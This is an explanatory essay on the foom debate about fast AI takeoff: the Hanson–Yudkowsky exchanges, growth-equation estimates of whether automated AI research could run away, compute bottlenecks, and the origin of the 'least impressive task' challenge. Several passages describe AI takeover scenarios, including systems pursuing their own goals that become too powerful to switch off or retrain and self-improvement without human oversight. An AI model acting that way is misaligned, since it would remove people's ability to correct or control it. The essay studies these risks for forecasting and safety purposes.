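# Foom denial and the challenge to name the least impressive task AI will still fail at in a year

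## What is foom, and what do its skeptics deny?

Foom is the idea that artificial intelligence could go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in days to months, mainly by improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about it at book length in 2008, and the argument has continued since. People who find foom plausible often challenge those who don't to name the least impressive thing they are confident AI will still be unable to do in a year or two. People who say they don't believe in foom doubt quite different things, and how much an answer can show depends on which of these the person answering doubts.

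### The basic terms

Takeoff is usually defined as the period between artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and superintelligence, meaning AI with far superhuman ability. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, traces this definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cotra finds both endpoints hard to define precisely and prefers to measure takeoff by its effects. For example, if AI in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make in each calendar year?

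Foom, which LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also calls hard takeoff, is the fast view of what happens once AI fully automates AI research. On this view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to invent what would have taken people centuries. On the view that Cotra labels slow, AI still speeds up the building of AI, but this feedback loop takes years because it depends on factories, chips and robots. The world would still be unrecognizable at the end of those years.

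Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. It ranges from a programmer using an AI assistant to a system that redesigns itself without human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, grants that it has no single starting moment, but thinks it useful to speak of the point where it has begun in earnest, when humans are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner. Someone can therefore agree that AI already helps build AI and still think foom implausible.

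A discontinuity is a jump in ability far above the earlier trend. Whether one has occurred depends on which quantity one measures. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow by this test if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that technology can improve smoothly without its effects growing smoothly. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, the pile was almost critical but produced almost no power.

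### From Good's explosion to the 2008 debate

The idea is much older than the word "foom". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). His argument doesn't specify a speed, so an explosion that took forty years would satisfy it. It also starts from a machine that is already better than everyone at every intellectual activity, which leaves open how far a weaker machine could improve itself.

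Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether one project would get far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts from the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky starts from optimization, which he defines as the power to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly arranging a car's parts will almost never produce something that drives, so a process that reliably does so has optimization power. Natural selection and human brains both have this power, but they stay nearly fixed while the things they design improve. Cats, for example, did not redesign the evolutionary process that produced them, and scientists build on earlier science with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would be different, because every improvement would also improve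 the designer. Yudkowsky expected such a system to get nowhere if it began below some threshold of ability, and otherwise to improve at a runaway pace, which could put the project that owned it far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson answered by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and reveal itself only when it can take over most industries. He asked whether readers would invest, then pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who had tried something like it. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could make a set of tools that improve one another, and in 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson argues that a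 few key insights are never enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, also from 2008, he added that a system with many interacting parts tends to improve smoothly, so the world economy, which has the most parts, should improve most smoothly of all.

Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. He thought the work of Engelbart's team did not feed back strongly enough into the team's own ability. Hanson replied that being able to change oneself does not bring the wisdom to make useful changes. They disagreed partly about growth models and bottlenecks, and partly about which precedents count. Hanson wanted to reason from human origins, farming and industry, the transitions that economists can measure. Yudkowsky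 thought that grouping self-improving AI with farming more or less assumed the conclusion.

The two met again in June 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation in AI design powerful enough to take the team from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. The motion did not mention when AI would arrive, so a person could have voted either way while expecting it in ten years or in three hundred.

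### Four claims that often travel together

"I don't believe in foom" can mean any of four claims, none of which implies the rest: that AGI is far off, that progress toward it and beyond it will be gradual, that no single project will pull far ahead of the others, or that AI will change the world slowly, however clever it gets.

Hanson holds the first three. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Asked in 2023 how long it would be until AI eclipses people at almost all tasks, he answered "Centuries", according to *2023 in AI predictions*, a compilation of forecasts. But he does expect AI to matter when it comes. In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky took him to be predicting, from the pattern of past growth spurts, that the next big innovation would make the world economy double every month. Yudkowsky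 objected that such an estimate ignored what the innovation was. He thought monthly doubling was far too fast for drugs that raised everyone's intelligence a little, and far too slow for self-improving AI.

Foom skeptics can also disagree about whether superintelligence is plausible at all. A blogger at Econlib agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came along, would come gradually and from many sources, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

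Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and earlier helped to invent the technique of training AI on human ratings, has long been the best-known example of someone who expects gradual change and is frightened anyway. Even his gradual change was fast, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, against roughly 3% for the world economy now. That was his earlier view, though, and what he says now sounds different. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. He called takeover "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'*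 (Field, 2026) reports that he sees meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the following week by Patel (2026), Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and spoke of a possible "rapid intelligence explosion". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, highlights his remark that there is very little chance of a transition that looks smooth. In 2018, Christiano was a clear example of a gradualist who took AI danger seriously. By late 2026 he gave a good deal of weight to something close to foom, though it would start from AI systems that are already powerful and widely used, and would follow years of visible progress.

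Cotra suspects that many people who are not particularly worried about extinction now believe both that AGI is near and that AI's effects will be slow. Cotra guesses that most people without that worry expect automated science to speed research up modestly, or merely to keep it from stagnating, which amounts to no takeoff at all. Cotra links to a 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, which suggests perhaps half a percentage point of extra growth. People with the very shortest timelines also tend to mean something milder by "AGI", so they start the clock earlier and appear to predict a longer takeoff.

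Slow economic growth does not count against foom, though, because Yudkowsky and Cowen both expect it. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at close to its usual rate until the world ended abruptly. He argued that even if an AI could design a vaccine in an hour, regulators would still hold the vaccine up until there was an AI able to go around them.

Many people now arguing about foom differ in degree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different and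 that either is alarming enough to need a plan.

"Foom denial" is therefore a poor name for a position. Opponents apply the label, few people would choose it for themselves, and its first use is unknown. "Denial" also suggests refusing to accept an established finding, but foom is a forecast. "Foom skeptic" is fairer, as long as one specifies which claims the skeptic doubts.

### Does the danger depend on the speed?

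In 2019, Hanson explained why suddenness would matter. If human-level AI is on average two centuries away and will arrive all at once with no warning, the chance that it arrives in any given year is about 1 in 200. He considered that high enough to justify preparing now, since nobody could do much after the event began. If progress instead comes in many small steps, and the field is perhaps halfway there, the chance of covering the remaining distance in the next five years is far lower. Early preparation then seems to Hanson like asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war.

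As evidence for small steps, he noted that citations to research papers follow much the same pattern in every field, with the few most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share of the total. He also noted that the best locomotives improved fairly steadily from about 1800 on. He conceded that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was a large step, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. This is decent evidence about technology that people improve, but, as Yudkowsky had argued, it bears only indirectly on technology that improves itself.

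Foom is a safety worry because if a single system passes in weeks from laboratory project to something that could seize control, its builders may get only one chance to give it the right goals. A mistake at that stage would be permanent, because the system would be too powerful for anyone to switch off or retrain. Some foom skeptics conclude that without foom, most of the danger goes away. They expect AI to take over more and more of the world's work through a long series of releases, none of them decisive, with people noticing the faults in each release and fixing them in the next, much as companies have done with chatbots.

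Those who think AI would be dangerous even without foom reply that the danger depends on whether some system eventually becomes too strong for anyone to contain if its goals are wrong, rather than on how quickly it gets there. They grant that practice on weaker systems is useful, but say it can't show us how to handle a system that could overpower us. They add that in a gradual takeover, the point of no return might pass without anyone noticing. Skeptics can still reply that a world full of capable AI would have enough checks to contain any one failure, or that earlier AI will by then have made the problem much easier. Both replies are claims about institutions and safety research. More time would clearly help, but the speed of AI progress doesn't settle either claim.

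By 2019 Hanson had noticed that many people were backing away from foom, and he complained that he had heard few other reasons for starting work on AI safety early. He did credit Christiano with a different argument, which he took to be that very intelligent agents serve their employers especially badly. Hanson objected that economists who study such relationships have not found this, but Christiano said that was not what he had meant. Christiano's 2026 warning does not prove that the case for early safety work holds without foom either, because he explains the risk over the next year mainly by pointing to the automation of AI research and the rapid gains that could follow.

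## Could AI research done by AI run away?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Good's intelligence explosion might not happen even if machines can design better machines, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Better AI can do more research, but harder problems require more research, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

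Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for weighing the two. In the foom dispute, people mostly apply it to a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone accelerate progress while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff lasting weeks or months would have to come mainly from software.

### The equation and two worked cases

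Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a given set of chips can do with it, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. The model is

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is the payoff from adding effort. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve only about 1.52 times as fast, because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the pace to about 0.71 of what it was, unless effort rises to make up for it.

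As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips. Software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of the same chips, so R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the dividing line at 1.

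If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. When A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the pace by 1.52 and the harder problems multiply it by 0.71, so the pace rises by about 7%. Each doubling therefore takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the eleventh takes half as long as the first. Because the times shrink by the same factor each time, they add up to a finite total, about 15 times the first doubling time. If the first doubling took a month, infinitely many doublings would fit into about fifteen months. No real process does that, so some limit must take effect before then, such as the smallest amount of computation a task can need, but the equation doesn't determine where that limit lies.

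If β rises to 0.75, r falls to 0.8. Software keeps improving, but each doubling of A slows the pace by about 10%, so the next doubling takes 1.11 times as long.

The two cases don't look very different at first. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take about 7.5 times as long as the first doubling when r is 1.2 and about 17 times as long when r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a month, software improves that much within a year and a half in both cases. If it takes two years, the same improvement takes about 15 or 34 years, and neither is anything like foom.

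Arguments about foom therefore depend on the starting pace as well as on r. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the start would be fast. They expect that shortly after AI can do all the work of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. With λ = 0.6, a hundredfold rise in research effort would make software improve about 16 times as fast.

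### How large is r?

We can estimate r from the past, because software has improved at a fairly steady rate while the number of people working on it has grown. A steady pace means that the gains from extra effort just offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (R). This is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

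For example, Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's work on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power the best programs needed for the same results fell to an eighteenth, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers took longer than that to double, r was above 1. After looking at several areas of machine learning and computer science, Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing.

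More recently, Tadepalli (2026) estimated in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which makes r about 1.07. Tadepalli also lists older estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho for computer chess (2024), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision (2025), and by Ho and Parker Whitfill for both computer vision and language models (2025).

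| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

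Only the chess study has a central estimate below 1, but four of the six ranges run from below 1 to above it. Both worked cases are compatible with most of this evidence.

All of these numbers are uncertain. The rate of software improvement is the hardest to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers often take the total gain in AI ability, subtract what extra computing power explains, and credit the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing every other input to the model would remove 24%.

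The measure of research effort is also crude. It is usually headcount, which mixes researchers with sales and operations staff and leaves out the chips used in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues try to count both people and chips. They take both effort and software to be tripling every year, which makes r exactly 1.

A more basic worry is that all this progress happened while the stock of chips was growing fast. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms had improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which a new algorithm helps only companies with enough chips to exploit it. Progress would then stop if the stock of chips stopped growing, however good the ideas were. But they also suggest that researchers may have looked for large-scale algorithms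 because they could count on more chips every year. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find different kinds of algorithms.

Even if r is above 1 today, it may not stay there. AI may be good at improving only some of the algorithms a system needs. Further progress on those soon makes little difference, because the neglected ones come to account for nearly all the remaining computation. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think temporary growth spurts are likely.

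Tadepalli objects that the equation treats research as a single quantity, which would imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model splits AI progress into efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI already handles, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of research labor doesn't grow.

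A runaway needs both to improve fast enough. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from the range of published evidence, and both did so in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of a runaway, because the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a runaway, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

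Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback loop currently has about 60% of the strength it would need to sustain itself, with AI doing only part of the research, and that it is getting stronger.

### Can ideas replace experiments?

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a company had a million automated researchers but the same data center, they would wait a very long time to run their experiments.

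How much this matters depends on how easily research labor and computing power can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using about 20% more computing per researcher, σ is about 2. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, where plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, where the scarce one becomes a bottleneck. When σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

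If researchers and chips are complements, a fixed supply of chips can severely limit how much additional researchers contribute. If the two inputs count equally and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, an unlimited supply of researchers working with the same chips as before would only double the total research effort.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how this changes the growth equation. If σ is above 1, the condition for a runaway is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of the research effort feeds back. With a share of one half, a λ of 0.6 works like 0.3, and growth fades out even with β = 0.5. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and growth can run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed staff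 of human researchers set off an explosion without AI.

The data used to estimate σ cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Two ways of analyzing the data gave opposite answers.

One analysis counts raw computing power. Over the period, computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, so labor and computing looked like good substitutes.

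The other analysis counts experiments close in size to the best current model. These cost more as the best models grow, so Whitfill and Wu divided research computing by the computing used to train the models themselves. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies didn't respond by using more people and fewer experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

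The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they want from small tests or have to test ideas at close to full size. If small tests are enough, raw computing power is the right thing to count, and its falling price helps researchers enormously. If not, cheaper computing helps much less, because the models keep growing too.

The data can't settle which is right. The companies don't publish how much computing goes to research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They concede that this could make the experiments estimate badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. The ratio itself is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90%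 of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The raw-computing estimate of 2.58 is also shaky. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make researchers and computing complements. In their model that is enough to prevent a runaway, but there could still be a large burst of progress before the shortage of chips slowed it down. If the two inputs count equally, a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would raise total research effort about 16-fold when σ is 0.89, compared with not quite twofold when σ is 0.5.

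Eth and Davidson agree that limited computing power and the months it can take to train each new model would slow things down, but they think there are plausible workarounds. Better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of some fixed level of ability, but not if the experiments have to be nearly as large as the best model. In that case, as Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms improve the experiments and the best model in the same proportion, so the company can't run more full-size experiments than before. An AI that was much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests could get around this, but I know of no way to estimate that skill from historical data on human researchers.

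### Barnett's demand for a mechanism

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and foom skeptic, argued in 2023 that ordinary progress cannot produce foom, so people who expect it need to identify a specific mechanism that would. He defined foom narrowly, as a scenario where a single AI or group of AIs quickly becomes much more powerful than the rest of civilization combined while people are still mostly in charge.

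To do that, he argued, an AI would have to develop a decisive technology on its own, along with the tools for making it and the tools for making those tools. He compared this to one person in 1950 trying to invent the microprocessors of 2023. Being somewhat smarter than the smartest people wouldn't be enough, he thought, and at ordinary rates of progress an AI wouldn't get much smarter than that in the time available. He said GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about a hundred times as much computing power as the model before, and a few more such increases would take up a significant part of the world economy.

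Barnett therefore proposed that foom would require effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to rise more than 10,000-fold within a year. He saw no likely source for such a jump. Most of the famous past breakthroughs had precursors, mattered less than people remembered, or came when few people worked on AI. Companies were already buying chips as fast as they could, so there was no large unused stock to switch on.

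The growth equation gives an idea of what meeting his bar would take. A 10,000-fold rise is about 13 doublings. If software supplied all of them within a year and r were 1.2, the first doubling would have to take about 40 days, compared with about seven and a half months at the current threefold improvement per year. With λ = 0.6, research effort would have to start at about 18 times its present level to double software that quickly. If r were 0.8, it would have to start at about 115 times its present level.

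Orders of magnitude more automated researchers could be enough to meet either threshold if labor can substitute for chips. But if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5, research effort could at most double, which would meet neither threshold. Recursive self-improvement is therefore a specific mechanism of the kind Barnett asked for, though a shortage of chips could prevent it.

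Another reason Barnett doubted foom was that he expected weaker AI to spread quickly through the economy, transform the world, and displace people from power before any system could foom. One commenter answered that whether self-improvement runs away doesn't depend on who is in charge, and that the AI systems then in charge would still have to deal with it. Barnett agreed, but thought people today should concentrate on giving those systems the right goals and the tools to solve the problem themselves. That is a sensible division of labor if he is right about the order of events. It doesn't make foom less likely to happen eventually, though Barnett also doubted that it would.

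Other commenters thought his bar was too high. One expected that AI as smart as the smartest people but substantially faster would be enough to start a chain of self-improvement. Another cited Davidson's model, in which the last few tasks that AI can't do hold back everything else, and progress leaps once AI masters them. In the median scenario, as the commenter described it, software efficiency rises a millionfold and hardware efficiency a thousandfold within a single year. But five years of double-digit economic growth come first, so AI would already have changed the world a great deal before this leap, much as Barnett expected.

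### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that foom could come from the discovery of a new kind of algorithm, a route Barnett had considered unlikely. Byrnes doesn't expect large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, to scale to superintelligence. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think these models are on a smooth path to it. He says many of them agree, when asked directly, that important changes in AI algorithms are possible, but he complains that they answer every other question about the future as if they expected none. He also says they tend to treat the old foom scenario as a joke, something people used to believe.

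If Byrnes is right, the estimates of r are much weaker evidence about whether AI research could run away. They describe how fast people have improved chess programs, image recognition and language models, and a new kind of algorithm might have many easy improvements left to find. It could also run on the huge number of chips that companies have bought for language models. People usually cite the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists, because it learns from far less text than a language model and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. But that doesn't show that anyone is close to finding the algorithm, or that its first version would work well.

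A critic in the comments gave about a 3% chance to an extreme form of the scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s (Nvidia data-center chips), or the equivalent in other chips, builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks. The estimate assumed that no larger group had built powerful AI first and that other developers weren't deliberately holding back. The critic said the figure was not very stable and would have gone slightly higher out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

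Companies had invested massively in AI before anything like superintelligence existed, which gradualists had predicted and foom believers had not. The critic thought this should shift the odds against foom by only about a factor of two, so a person who had been 90% confident in sudden takeoff would still be about 82% confident.

The critic's 3% applies to a very specific scenario, not to foom in general. The critic gave about a 10% chance that a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of progress would come before AI could fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one would come at any point before vastly superhuman AI. The critic also thought that AI might pass through the human range unusually fast. At the time, each tenfold increase in effective compute seemed to improve language models by about one standard deviation of human performance. If that rose to between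 four and six standard deviations, AI could go from ordinary to far beyond the best people in months, or possibly weeks.

The critic expected a takeoff lasting between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. This forecast did not depend much on language models being the final technology. The critic gave a 65% chance that they would essentially scale to full automation of AI research, if AGI came before 2035, but only about a 30% chance that superintelligence would come basically from scaling them up. The critic expected a gradual takeoff mainly because new abilities tend to appear first in systems that use a lot of computing power, and because the first version of a technology is usually bad.

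Another commenter accepted most of this, but thought that a new kind of algorithm would probably take off faster than language models had. This person also expected AI's usefulness to employers to jump even if its reliability improved smoothly. While an AI makes occasional mistakes, an employer has to pay a good deal for someone to check its work. Once mistakes become rare enough that nobody needs to check, that labor cost drops abruptly to nothing.

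### Would a runaway in the laboratory matter?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff because they believe that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow. They restate this thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and apply it even to a future in which AI improves its own capabilities. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in organizations and laws, so making the system more capable doesn't remove them.

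They think the outside world also limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many cars on the road until earlier ones had proved reliable. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra distinguishes two delays in this argument. Developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan similarly argues in a set of slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing.

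Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI research will run away. The number of papers doubles in less than two years, but they see few signs that fundamental ideas change any faster. Researchers have often crowded around popular methods, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of a decade. They note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect that reliance to increase gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement arrives.

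In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that there will be no single moment and that progress will be continuous. But a continuous curve can still be very steep. The group compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which still mostly use decades-old statistical methods for their predictions. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often with little involvement from their institutions. More importantly, an intelligence explosion would need only the AI companies to adopt AI quickly. They face little regulation, know the technology better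 than anyone, and already use their newest models in their own work.

As for learning from the real world, the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because current AI learns inefficiently from examples, and that this could improve along with everything else. One reader replied that teenagers may be reusing balance and steering abilities that took millions of years to evolve, which AI developers can't simply copy. This is a fair objection to the example, but it gives no reason to think that AI can never learn much more efficiently than it does now.

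The reply about AI companies is the strongest of these, because slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow research inside a laboratory. But a runaway in AI research would only reach the wider world if success at that research carries over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues model the possibility that it doesn't. AI might get better at improving algorithms at an accelerating rate, since a computer can check the results quickly, while getting better at messier work no faster than before, because that depends on data from outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about most of the economy for some time, even during a runaway in the laboratories. That could change if the research AI found a way to learn from far fewer examples, since the shortage of outside data would then matter much less.

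## Where did the "least impressive" question come from, and what was it meant to show?

The best-known version of the challenge comes from Yudkowsky (2017), *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay about how far away AGI is rather than about foom. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for anyone to do useful safety work yet. He thought they were in practice proposing to wait for a sign that AGI was near, and he argued that no sign would ever be clear enough for everyone to accept.

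The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially safe to leave. He expected plenty of warning signs from AI, but none that would make it socially safe to react.

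### The panel

Yudkowsky once attended a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, although two stayed quiet. During audience questions, he asked the panel to name the "least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years.

After a silence, two panelists replied, sounding less sure than the panel had been about AGI. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, on which programs had recently scored between 50 and 60%, and was "quite confident" that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years.

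A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. People see this at once because they know how objects fit into containers. A test uses a random sentence from each pair, so a program that always chooses the nearest noun, for example, will be right only half the time. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these puzzles in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

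The practice of asking researchers for such limits is older than the panel. A reader of the essay pointed out that a user of the forum LessWrong had asked AI researchers a similar question in interviews in 2011. Later versions of the question shortened the two years to one, or replaced the date with a particular model. In 2022, for example, a LessWrong user asked for the least impressive thing GPT-4 would be unable to do.

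People now often put the question to foom skeptics, but it was originally aimed at the panelists because they were confident that AGI was far off. It was not aimed at people who expect AGI within ten years, followed by a slow takeoff. When another reader complained that the essay assumed a sudden leap in AI, someone replied that Yudkowsky argues for that separately.

### The argument

Yudkowsky's reasoning goes roughly like this:

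1. The panelists were confident that AGI was decades away, so they were ruling something out for at least the next ten years.
2. It is easier to say what AI won't do in two years than in ten, because fewer discoveries can happen in the meantime.
3. Anyone who understands AI progress well enough to make the ten-year claim should therefore be able to name lesser feats that are out of reach for two years, and should have them ready.
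4. The panelists fell silent, and then only two of them gave answers, both hesitant.
5. Their confidence about AGI therefore did not come from a model of AI progress.

Yudkowsky thought it came from a wish to dampen hype and win some predictable applause. He believed the panelists then tried to work out what they could predict and found that it was very little, and he gave them credit for that. In his words, "the two-year problem is hard and the ten-year problem is laughably hard."

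Yudkowsky also cited *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of machine learning researchers. As he reports the results, the 352 respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. But some of them, chosen at random, were asked about every task instead, and they answered 44 years. Occupations are made of tasks, so a forecaster with a consistent model shouldn't give such different dates.

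Yudkowsky blamed a sense of which answer was socially desirable. A commenter suggested instead that the people asked about occupations may have felt obliged to make their final date especially late, because they had already given dates for several particular jobs, including one they expected to be automated very late. The commenter still took the gap as strong evidence that the respondents hadn't thought about the question for even five minutes. That supports Yudkowsky's suspicion about long-range forecasts, whichever explanation is right.

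### The Wrights, Fermi and Aird's objections

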